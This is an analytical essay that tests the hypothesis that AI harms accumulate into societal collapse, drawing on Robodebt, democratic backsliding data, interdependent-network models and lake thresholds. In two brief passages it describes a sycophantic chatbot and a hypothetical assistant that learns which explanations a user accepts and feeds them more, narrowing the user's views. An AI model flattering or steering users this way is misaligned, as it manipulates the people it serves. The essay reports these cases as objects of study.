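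The argument about hidden decisions is more convincing. Robodebt reduced a legal question about what counts as income to simple division, and hundreds of thousands of people were billed for the result. But the harm came from making people disprove a debt that nobody had properly established, which a government can do with or without AI. Similarly, Hartzog and Silbey write in a footnote that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, but they leave out the officials who demanded the money and the judges who let them.

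They also argue that AI cannot show moral courage. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on. Replacing such people with machines could remove a vital safeguard. But human dissent only protects an institution if someone in charge listens, and the Australian government carried on with Robodebt for years after people warned against it.

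The evidence cited for isolation is a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for others. About half then saw the sender as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. That could damage a workplace, but people probably also think less of colleagues who send them bad work done without AI, so the survey can't show how much of the effect comes from AI.

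The legal scholar Andrew Perlman raises a more basic objection, summarised in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI makes institutions worse, but he asks "relative to what?" They seem to compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones, whereas real courts are often slow and expensive. If AI helped a court decide a case in three months instead of two years, that could strengthen the rule of law even if the judges lost some skill. A fair test would take similar courts or agencies, only some of which adopted AI, and compare how their delays, errors and rates of successful appeal changed after the adoption.

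Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution using AI loses either way, because staff lose skill when the AI is right and the institution fails when it is wrong. No measurement of AI's accuracy could count against this part of their argument. Researchers can test it only by measuring the two losses separately, for instance by checking whether staff can still do the work without AI and whether they still catch its mistakes.

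*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) ends with a warning more cautious than its title. As quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, it warns that institutions will dissolve "without rules" to limit the spread of AI. If rules could prevent the damage, the outcome depends on whether people make and enforce them in time.

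## Whether damage is repaired faster than it builds up

Courts and parliaments eventually stopped Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, and people have caught many of AI's smaller failures too. The second premise is that such corrections cannot keep up with the damage.

### The arithmetic of repair

A city's potholes show how harm and repair interact. Suppose new potholes open every winter, and each year road crews fill half the potholes the city had when the year began. If 5 new ones open each year, the number of potholes settles at 10, because the crews then fill 5 a year. If 10 open each year, the number settles at 20, so doubling the yearly harm doubles the damage, but the damage still levels off.

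In symbols, D is the stock of damage, I is the new damage each year, and r is the share that people repair:

D(next year) = D + I − rD

The stock stops changing when rD equals I, so it settles at I/r.

Now suppose the potholes also break the crews' trucks, so that a city with more potholes fills a smaller share of them:

r = 0.5 / (1 + D/20)

With 20 potholes the crews fill a quarter of them each year, and with 180 they fill only 5%. The same winters now have very different results:

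| New damage each year | Stock if people always repair half | Stock if damage slows repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 18 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | Grows without limit |

In the last column, the crews fill 10D/(20 + D) potholes a year. This number rises towards 10 as the roads get worse but never reaches it, so the crews can never keep up in a city where 10 new potholes form each year.

For a long time, a city that gets 9 new potholes a year looks much like one that gets 10. If both start with perfect roads, they have 41 and 48 potholes after ten years, and nobody could tell from those totals that only the first city's count will ever level off. The damage is also slow to undo. If milder winters added 5 potholes a year instead of 9, the city with broken trucks would need more than 40 years to get from 180 potholes down to 40. Crews who still filled half the potholes each year would need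 three years.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the accumulative hypothesis requires. If AI leaves people's ability to repair damage intact, a steady flow of harm produces a limited amount of damage. Damage would keep growing if the flow did, but AI cannot spread to new users and tasks forever. A steady flow can cause runaway damage only if AI also weakens people's ability to repair it. This may be happening where papers and security reports arrive faster than anyone can check them.

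Even then, the city recovers eventually if the winters improve. The second premise could therefore be true without any collapse being permanent.

### Whether people push back

Jedlička faults the slow-catastrophe scenarios for leaving out opposition and points out that the history of technology is full of conflict. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

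He also draws on *reactance* theory, which predicts that people who feel they are losing a freedom will try to get it back. An AI system that watches its users and tells them what to do may make some of them loyal and others rebellious.

Kasirzadeh does allow for some repair. In a footnote she discusses a threshold past which "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process", so she assumes that balancing feedback exists and eventually fails. But her scenario includes no explanation of why so much of that feedback fails, and her argument depends on one.

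AI met plenty of resistance in 2026. The AP-NORC poll in late September found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and in November groups that wanted light regulation lost some of the races they had spent the most on. But public opinion doesn't repair damage by itself, and a general wish for AI to slow down doesn't show which harm to fix.

Lawsuits and laws are more direct. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024. About a year later, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. That same month, the company and Google agreed to settle the mother's case and several others.

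This is balancing feedback of the kind Jedlička has in mind. But the company introduced its restriction nearly two years after the boy's death, even though there was a named victim, a written record of the conversations and one company to sue. Someone who never learned to diagnose a patient without AI has no obvious case against anybody. Lawsuits will probably correct AI's visible harms much faster than the diffuse ones, which the accumulative hypothesis mostly relies on.

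Resistance can also fail or do damage of its own. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost theirs. He thinks a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. The anger may also be misdirected. He points out that the political effect of layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames.

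So his critique makes a smooth worldwide decline less likely, especially because he expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt and regulate AI differently. If one of them finds a good remedy for some harm, the others can copy it. But the critique does not show that damage will be repaired faster than it builds up.

### Ozone, lead, climate and social media

Societies have corrected some slow harms from technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which has since eliminated almost 99% of the chemicals it controls.

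Damage can last long after its cause has been stopped. The ozone layer is still recovering because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only in about 2066.

Leaded petrol took much longer to correct. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by the end of 1924 several workers who made the lead additive had died of poisoning. Research paid for by the industry reassured officials for decades. The American government did not act until the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new limits on smog. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By then, several generations of children had breathed the lead.

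With climate change, repair has so far been too slow. Governments signed a treaty on it in 1992, yet the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Cheap solar and wind power have slowed the rise but not ended it.

People still disagree about how much damage social media has done. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which using social media went with feeling better for some, worse for others and about the same for the rest. A government that looked only at the average could miss the teenagers who were suffering, or restrict something that helped many of the others. Australia began barring under-16s from holding accounts in December 2025, about 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public.

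CFCs were unusually easy to deal with because scientists could measure the ozone, a few companies made the gases, and those companies could develop substitutes. But fossil fuels were used throughout the economy before most people understood the danger. AI is like CFCs in that a few companies make the leading systems. In most other ways it is closer to social media, because its effects vary from person to person and many of its users would be unhappy to lose it.

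Four cases are far too few to give a rate of success, and we know about them only because somebody eventually noticed the harm. Jedlička also warns about survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped traps created by their technologies, but only the societies that survived can take comfort from this, and nothing guarantees that we will be as lucky with AI.

### How often democracies recover

The record of democratic decline is a larger sample. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg uses the judgements of thousands of experts to rate how democratic countries were each year, so its researchers can count how often a decline was followed by a recovery.

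*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) has the most encouraging figures. It found that countries reversed 48% of the declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, and 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 93% of the reversals, democracy returned to its old level or a higher one. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline began.

These figures cover every kind of government, including dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that in 36 of the 68 recoveries to roughly the old level, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end.

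Nord and Lindberg (2025) looked only at the 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In about 80% of these, democracy broke down. It later returned in 46% of all cases, or 42% since 1994. A democracy in decline therefore usually fails before anyone repairs it, although more than half of democracies since 1994 never began to decline.

Recent recoveries of democracy have seldom lasted. Bianchi and colleagues found that nearly 90% of countries that had lost democracy and regained it since 1994 fell below the level they had returned to within five years. Only Mali and Malawi held that level for five years, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth.

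*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) examines a form of decline closer to the accumulative hypothesis, in which elected governments erode democracy piece by piece. Of the 25 countries where this had happened since 1990, only four had returned to their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had stayed there for more than five years. The other three began to recover in 2021 or later, too recently to have lasted that long. Even Sri Lanka's recovery is doubtful. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the president who had promised to limit his own powers tried in 2018 to replace the prime minister with his own authoritarian predecessor, whose brother won the presidency a year later.

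Countries often repair democracy, but the repairs are often temporary. Nord and Lindberg listed Zambia as a recent case of recovery, and a year later Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, used it to illustrate how fragile such recoveries can be. They counted 44 countries in which democracy was declining in 2025 and 18 in which it was improving, ten of them after an earlier decline. In 2005, democracy was declining in 12 countries and improving in 27.

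Recoveries can fail because the decline damaged the institutions that carry out repairs. Poland's Law and Justice party took power in 2015 and filled the country's constitutional court with loyalists. After the party lost power in 2023, the court obstructed the new government's attempts to free public broadcasting from political control. Bianchi and colleagues explain that such a government can either follow the rules and let its opponents block reform, or break the rules and weaken the rule of law further.

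This is evidence that damage can slow its own repair, as it does in the city with broken trucks, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Poland's rulers chose which judges to appoint, whereas a chatbot that floods a court with bad briefs has no plan to keep the court from recovering. Unintended harm may be easier to undo, if only because fewer people are trying to prevent the repair. But pressure from abroad seems to have helped many democracies recover, and that help would be scarcer if AI weakened institutions everywhere at once.

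### Why gradual harm is hard to notice

A decline is easiest to stop early. Carolina Plescia, a political scientist, told Rudolphina, the University of Vienna's magazine, that the process becomes much harder to reverse once institutions are damaged. But people are least likely to agree that anything is wrong in the early stages.

Somer and McCoy describe Turkey's 2010 referendum on 26 constitutional changes. Most were popular reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but a few made it easier for the government to fill the courts with its supporters. Many voters who cared about democracy judged the changes one at a time, decided that the good ones outnumbered the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw the government accumulating power, and were accused of alarmism. Somer and McCoy argue that Britain's vote to leave the European Union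 posed no imminent threat to democracy, though it looked far more dramatic.

Raising the alarm also has drawbacks. Venezuela's opposition denounced a referendum as fraudulent in 2004, then struggled to persuade its own supporters to vote. It boycotted the next year's legislative elections, which helped the ruling party take full control of the legislature. The opposition parties united and won a large majority in 2015, about a decade and a half into the decline. By then the threat was obvious, but the government had already taken over the supreme court.

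Harm from AI may build up without any single event, such as a referendum, for people to argue about. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing to object to. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it harder to consider other views.

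They give three reasons why such harm escapes notice. It has no striking event to attract attention and no single bad output to inspect. It is also hard to attribute. If someone grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may be using it because they are lonely. And it is hard to measure, since researchers must choose which outcome to follow, for how long, and what to compare it with. Li and colleagues call it *trajectory neglect* when harms that depend on a history of use are underestimated because safety tests concentrate on single outputs and vivid disasters.

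In one experiment, people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees too readily with its users, for three weeks and came to find real social interaction less satisfying. In another, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant differences in the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because they chose how much to use it, the experiment can't show whether the extra use was the cause.

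So a lack of visible harm is only weak evidence of safety. It is not evidence of hidden harm either, and a hypothesis about invisible damage can easily become unfalsifiable. Li and colleagues avoid this by insisting that researchers specify a bad outcome in advance and then test for it. They also accept that long-term use may do people good.

### When each step looks safe

Even if people understood that small harms add up, they might still approve every step. Vredenburgh explains why, using the philosopher Johanna Thoma's work on the *precautionary principle*, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies that have a high enough chance of causing very serious harm.

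The principle gives different results depending on whether a regulator applies it to uses of AI separately or together. Suppose the regulator rejects anything with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new use of AI adds a 0.01% chance. Each use passes, but if the risks are independent, a thousand of them have a combined chance of about 9.5%. The regulator would have rejected them as a group, but approves them all because nobody submits them together.

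Knowing that the total damage is close to the limit hardly helps. The limit is usually vague, so one more AI system never seems to be the one that crosses it, and each system has benefits that are easy to point to. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about whether politicians will take the wider view, given how they have responded to climate change.

A regulator could try to avoid the problem by adding up the expected harm from each use, however small, instead of applying a limit. That works if each use adds the same amount of harm, but not if damage slows repair. In the city with broken trucks, an increase from 5 to 6 new potholes a year raises the eventual total from 20 to 30, while an increase from 8 to 9 raises it from 80 to 180. An official who used the effect of the first increase to predict the effect of the second would underestimate it tenfold.

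A cap on the total is a better solution. The Montreal Protocol limited how much CFC each country could produce and consume, so nobody had to decide whether one more can of hairspray was dangerous. But governments can measure CFCs in tonnes. Harm to a society's knowledge or institutions has no comparable unit, so a regulator can't cap it.

Vredenburgh also considers waiting for an accident bad enough to make people act. This is a poor plan for slow damage, because a system that is losing resilience may absorb every shock until it is close to collapse. On some moral views, it would also be wrong for officials to keep safety rules lax in the hope that a disaster will prompt action, because they would be using its victims merely as a means to protect everyone else.

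### What could be monitored

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful because nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, since it calls for targeted monitoring of thresholds, harms that compound, and early warning signals.

This doesn't work as a defence of the hypothesis, because needing a lot of work to check doesn't make a claim more likely. It is much better as advice, since the measurements would be useful whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and they could show that she is wrong.

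The most informative thing to monitor would be repair. Totals of damage give little warning, as the two cities with 41 and 48 potholes show. The share that people repair gives much more. In the city that gains 9 a year, that share falls from 50% to 16% within the first ten years, long before the total approaches 180. For AI, researchers could record:

- how long it takes to correct a harm after someone first reports it
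- how often the same failure returns after a fix
- how many staff still have the time and skill to investigate complaints
- whether people who win an appeal actually get the decision reversed

Repair times are already easy to measure in individual cases. Robodebt ended about five years after government lawyers first questioned its method. Character.AI restricted its chatbots about a year after the first lawsuit. With several hundred repair times like these, researchers could see whether repair is getting slower as AI use grows. They would have to compare similar harms, because institutions tend to fix the easy problems first, and the remaining ones would take longer to fix even if the institutions had not weakened. If repair times held steady or fell while AI use kept growing, that would be strong evidence against the second premise.

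Measurements should also start early, to provide a baseline for later ones. British scientists could recognise the loss of ozone in 1985 because their Antarctic station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. The ALEKS records of students' mathematics are similarly valuable because they began years before ChatGPT.

For harm to individuals, Li and colleagues propose that companies test how a chatbot behaves over many sessions, including whether it reuses a vulnerability it has inferred or becomes more confident in an interpretation without new evidence. Tests with simulated users can reveal such patterns, but only studies of real people can show whether the patterns do damage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring requires access to private conversations, so it could become the surveillance it was meant to guard against. Well-meant remedies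 can also backfire. They cite an experiment in which showing people opposing political views on social media increased polarisation.

Monitoring also covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers did not foresee how many people would turn to AI companions, or the delusions that some users develop after long conversations with chatbots. Many had predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but that had not happened. They conclude that governments should rely less on prediction and more on institutions that can respond quickly to whatever happens.

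They also think there is time for this, because AI does its good and harm when people use it, and organisations change their habits slowly. That is reassuring about hospitals and government departments, but less so about arXiv, where submissions doubled in two years without any organisation changing its habits, because individual authors could start using AI on their own. Places like that need spare capacity before the harm arrives, such as extra moderators, judges and inspectors, who would be useful even if nobody had predicted the particular harm.

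## Whether harms in one domain worsen another

The third premise is that damage in one domain makes damage in another worse. If this is false, hospitals, courts and newspapers could still all decline at the same time, but people could fix these problems one at a time.

Harms in one domain could worsen harms in another in two ways. One harm may cause another, as when a bank failure puts people out of work. Or two harms may *interact*, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

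Suppose that during an epidemic, false health advice alone would cause 100 extra deaths in a city, and a hospital software failure alone would cause 200. If the two together cause 300, the harms add. If they cause 450, the harms amplify each other, perhaps because the advice makes more people ill just when hospitals can treat fewer. If they cause only 240, the harms partly offset each other, perhaps because some people who believe the advice avoid hospitals anyway, so the software failure doesn't affect them.

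In symbols, the interaction is

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

where E is the effect of a harm. In the three cases, I is 0, 150 and −60. To measure it, researchers have to know what happens with neither harm, with each alone, and with both. A study that follows one harm and its consequences can show that damage crosses domains, but not that two harms amplify each other.

### Damage that crosses domains

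Banking crises seem to damage politics. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compiled the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Adjusted for economic growth and inflation, the rise was about 30%, so a party on 10% would reach 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Government majorities also shrank, and street protests increased.

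Hard times of any kind might drive voters to extremes, so Funke and colleagues also looked at downturns without a banking crisis. Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect, and even severe slumps had a much smaller effect than banking crises. The main doubt is whether banking crises cause the shift to extremes, since a weak government might both fail to supervise its banks and lose voters to extremists.

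Hungary provides a better test of cause. Many households there had borrowed in foreign currencies, and their debts jumped when the Hungarian currency unexpectedly fell. Gyöngyösi and Verner (2019), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Political Extremism*, compared areas with more and fewer of these loans. Where the fall raised household debt by 10 percentage points relative to income, the far-right party Jobbik gained about 3 points. Foreign-currency debt accounted for a fifth of the far right's rise. The published version, *Financial Crisis, Creditor‐Debtor Conflict, and Populism* (2022), adds that the far right had promised these borrowers aggressive debt relief, so some of them may have been drawn by that promise more than by the party's extremism.

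Damage to the news can also harm public finances. American local governments borrow by selling bonds, and lenders demand higher interest from a government they think is badly run. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, found that in the three years after a local newspaper closed, interest rates on new local bonds rose by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. The rise was 10.6 basis points for bonds repaid from a particular project's income, where officials can more easily misuse the money. On an average bond issue of $65 million lasting ten years, ten basis points add $650,000 in interest. Local governments also took on about four more employees per 1,000 residents, as we might expect if officials become careless when no reporter is watching.

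The obvious doubt is that a failing local economy could both close the newspaper and worry lenders. Gao and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Rates rose 7.3 basis points more in counties that lost a newspaper than in neighbouring counties of similar population.
- A closure raised rates by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but had no significant effect in counties with many.
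- Closures brought on by the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' classified advertising, raised rates by four to six basis points.

The Craigslist test assumes that the website affected bonds only by causing newspapers to close, which is hard to prove. Still, only an unusual local slump would produce all three results. They are good evidence that the damage spread from one domain to another, but a town can easily survive paying a tenth of a percentage point more in interest. AI could also hurt newspapers if people get their news from chatbots instead, but whether lenders would react the same way is unknown.

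### Harms that amplify each other

Earlier research had found that American states tend to be worse governed when their capital is far from their economic centre. Gao and colleagues also found that a newspaper closure raised rates by 12.3 basis points in those states, compared with 5.5 elsewhere. If the effects of weak government and losing a newspaper simply added together, a closure would have raised rates by the same amount in both groups. The extra 6.8 basis points suggest that the two problems amplify each other, although states with remote capitals may differ in other ways that make newspapers more important.

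The pandemic is a much larger case. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted them for differences such as income, altitude and season, and compared them with 28 features of each country. Countries where people trusted one another more had fewer infections. If the link is causal, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if trust between people had been at least as high everywhere as it was in Denmark. The same calculation for trust in government gives 13%. Official ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infections.

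Distrust can't cause Covid infections unless the virus is already spreading. If these links are causal, distrust and the virus therefore interact, meaning they do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone.

It is doubtful whether the links are causal. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to find causes. They tested each feature separately, and distrustful countries also tend to be unequal and corrupt, so the apparent effect of trust may be due to something else. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their country had coped.

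*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids some of these problems by comparing counties within one country, using surveys from before the pandemic. Counties with more trust had fewer deaths, even after adjustment for income, inequality and how people voted. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared about 35 mostly rich countries and also found fewer deaths where trust was higher, but trust mattered less as the pandemic went on.

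But Casey also describes a study of 107 countries in which more trust in other people went with worse outcomes, perhaps because people took fewer precautions around those they trusted. In another study, governments lost more trust where more people died. Distrust might then lead to deaths that lead to more distrust, in a reinforcing feedback. Part of the link between trust and Covid outcomes would also exist because deaths reduced trust.

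### Networks that depend on each other

Physicists have worked out how a failure could pass back and forth between two systems until both collapse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a power grid and the computer network that controls it. In the simplest version of the model, each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the station for electricity.

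Suppose a random failure knocks out some of the stations. The computers they supply stop too, which cuts some of the remaining computers off from the main part of their network. In the model, computers that are cut off don't work, so the stations they control shut down. Those shutdowns cut off more stations, which stops more computers, and so on until the failures die out or nothing is left.

If each station and computer has four links on average within its own network, the model's equations give these results:

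| Knocked out at the start | Still working in a network on its own | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and falls apart completely only after losing 75% of its parts. A pair of dependent networks does only somewhat worse at first, but it collapses completely once the initial damage passes about 39%. Someone who had seen the pair cope with losses of 20% and 30% would have little reason to expect the collapse.

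A few hubs with many links help hold a single network together after random failures. They help less when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

In this work's model, parts fail when they lose their partner or their connection to the rest of the network. Nothing in the model carries a load, so Kasirzadeh misreads the work in citing it as showing how local failures can overload other components.

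The sudden collapse depends on the strict assumptions that each part relies completely on one randomly chosen partner, has no backup, and isn't repaired during the cascade. A hospital with a diesel generator doesn't fit these assumptions, because it has backup power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found, in a paper cited by *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), that weaker dependence between the networks makes the collapse gradual again.

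Buldyrev and colleagues mention social systems as well as engineered ones, but they checked their equations only against computer simulations. Courts depend on reliable information, and newspapers depend on courts to protect them. But a court can keep working for years with a poor local press, so this dependence is probably much weaker than a computer's dependence on its power supply.

### Entangled crises

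Researchers use the word *polycrisis* for several crises so entangled that together they do more harm than they would separately. For example, a war might raise food prices just when poor countries are struggling to repay their debts. Amplification on this global scale is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the same war in a world without the debts.

One way to look for links between risks is to ask people which ones they think are connected. Kasirzadeh points to a map of linked global risks by the World Economic Forum, which bases such maps on a survey of experts. A thick line between misinformation and political polarisation on such a map shows that many respondents think the two are linked. It doesn't show whether they are right, or which one causes the other. The experts may also have got the idea from the same reports and news stories, which would make their agreement weaker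 evidence of a link.

Climate scientists can do better because they know more about the physical links. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how large parts of the climate system affect one another. For instance, melting Arctic sea ice adds fresh water to the North Atlantic and weakens an ocean current, which can reduce rainfall over the Amazon. As the forest dies back, it releases carbon that warms the planet further.

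In the models reviewed, such interactions substantially increase the risk from global warming. But researchers often use simplified models for this, so the results show what would happen if the assumed links were right. A similar model of society would rest on assumptions with much less support, because we can't use physics to work out how strongly unemployment affects trust.

### AI as a connector

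For AI, the third premise requires one AI-caused harm to worsen another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with her imagined world of 2040, not with a measured case.

Software security allows a rough check. If the surge in flaw reports and AI's help to attackers amplified each other, flaws would go unfixed for longer and attackers would exploit a larger share of them. That share held steady in 2026 despite the surge, which is weak evidence against amplification. It is weak because AI may be finding many minor flaws that no attacker wants, which would hide a rise in the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit.

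Lost skill may also worsen the harm from unreliable AI, since people who have lost a skill may be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have measured lost skill and AI's errors separately. To test whether they interact, researchers could train some doctors with AI and others without it, then give half of each group a tool with deliberate errors. If the errors did more damage among the doctors who had trained with AI, that would suggest the two harms amplify each other.

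AI might also make harms more likely to interact by connecting systems that used to be separate. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn that as companies and governments build AI into power, water, food and transport, a local failure could spread "across previously disconnected domains".

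One way harms in one domain could worsen another is through direct dependence. An expert on the oil and gas industry told Schön and colleagues that companies use AI at every stage from exploration to leak detection, while operators of some new data centres want their own direct gas connections. The gas industry would then rely on AI, and AI on gas, much as the power stations and computers rely on each other in the physicists' model. The real dependence is surely weaker than in the model, since a gas company can still run a pipeline without AI.

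The other cause would be reliance on the same few AI models. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water company each lose their AI system one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three lose their systems on the same day once in a million days. If they all use the same model and lose it together, all three are without AI one day in 100.

Each organisation still has the same number of bad days as before, so sharing a model increases the total harm only if failures do more damage when they happen at the same time. They might do so if, for example, all three organisations needed the same emergency engineers.

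Schön and colleagues also describe a loop between business and government in which large AI companies weaken regulation, weak regulation rewards companies that ignore environmental damage, and competition encourages secrecy, which makes customers more dependent on the companies. Their example of the first step is the European Union's AI Act, whose environmental rules became weaker during the final negotiations. Even if companies caused that change, it is evidence for only that step.

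The assessment covers only environmental risks and is based on a literature review and interviews with six people, two for each of three industries. Schön and colleagues say the interviews are meant to illustrate their argument and cannot show how common the problems are. Their work is useful for deciding where to look for new connections, but it cannot show how often failures spread through them.

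A long outage of a widely used AI model would be a better test. Researchers could compare organisations that relied on the model with similar ones that used a different provider. They could also check whether the disruption spread to customers and suppliers who did not use AI.

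## Thresholds and lost resilience in ecology

The fourth premise is that there is a threshold beyond which society suddenly collapses, and that society is losing the resilience that keeps it from reaching that threshold. Without one, harms that worsen one another might still make society decline, but only gradually. Most of the theory behind this premise comes from ecologists, who have spent more than fifty years studying how fish stocks, forests and lakes collapse.

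### Steady catches and fragile fish

From 1898 to 1940, fishing crews took around six million pounds of trout a year from Lake Michigan. Catches rose for four years, and then the population collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, seems to have triggered the collapse, although few lampreys had arrived by then.

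Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, argued that fishing had already left the trout vulnerable to collapse. Crews were probably catching as many trout as the population could replace, so it could not withstand even a few extra deaths. He thought that without the lamprey, a change in the climate or a new competitor would have had the same effect. Under the accumulative hypothesis, society could collapse in a similar way, with a small trigger following decades of strain and little obvious trouble.

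Holling distinguished resilience from *stability*, by which he meant how quickly a system returns to its usual state and how little it fluctuates. A system can have one without the other. In the forests of eastern Canada, an insect called the spruce budworm is very rare for decades, then multiplies and devastates the mature fir trees. Its numbers are highly unstable, but the outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, so the forest as a whole persists. The trout, by contrast, lost their resilience while catches held up for forty years.

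So a hospital may be fragile even if it performs steadily, or sturdy even if it has a crisis every few years. Holling admitted that his examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered completely. Most of these were open to their surroundings, so species could return from elsewhere. A country with healthy neighbours has a similar advantage.

### A lake with two states

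Lakes are the standard example of a threshold. Phosphorus from sewage and fertiliser feeds algae, which turn clear water murky. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled this with one equation. In a simplified version, the amount of phosphorus in the water, x, changes at the rate

a − bx + x^p/(1 + x^p)

Here a is the phosphorus that flows in from outside, and bx is what the lake loses as water flows out and particles sink. The last term is phosphorus that returns to the water from the mud, and p sets how abruptly this begins. With p = 8, the mud returns only 0.004 when x is 0.5, but it returns 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.96 when x is 1.5. This is a reinforcing feedback, because more phosphorus in the water brings more out of the mud.

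Suppose b is 1 and the input is 0.5. When x is 1, the lake gains 0.5 from outside and 0.5 from the mud and loses 1, so the phosphorus level stays the same. The level also stays the same at about 0.50 and 1.45. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, picture the lake as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Here the valleys are at 0.50 and 1.45, and the top of the hill between them is at 1. If the level is slightly below 1, the lake clears, and if it is slightly above, the lake turns murky.

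As the input changes, the hill moves:

| Input | Clear level | Tipping level | Murky level | Largest sudden dose the clear lake can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | None | None | Any |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | None | None | 1.68 | No clear state |

As pollution inputs rise from 0.40 to 0.65, the phosphorus in the clear lake rises roughly in step, but the dose the lake can absorb shrinks by 85%. Somebody who tested the water every summer would see a modest decline in its quality and could easily miss the loss of resilience.

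The thresholds are where a small rise in x increases the return from the mud by exactly as much as it increases the loss. With b = 1 and p = 8, this means

8x^7/(1 + x^8)^2 = 1

The equation holds when x is about 0.77 or 1.20. Inputs of 0.66 and 0.39, respectively, keep the lake at those levels. Once the input passes 0.66, the clear state no longer exists, and the phosphorus climbs to about 1.64. Bringing the input back to 0.65 hardly helps, because the lake stays murky until the input falls below 0.39. This gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, means that undoing the shift takes a cut of about 40%, although a tiny cut would have prevented it.

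Real lakes can be just as slow to recover. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80%. Eight years later the lake still had oxygen-free water because its mud kept releasing phosphorus, according to a case summary by Meyers for the Resilience Alliance, a research network. The delay could be hysteresis, or the mud could have held a large store of phosphorus that was slowly running out.

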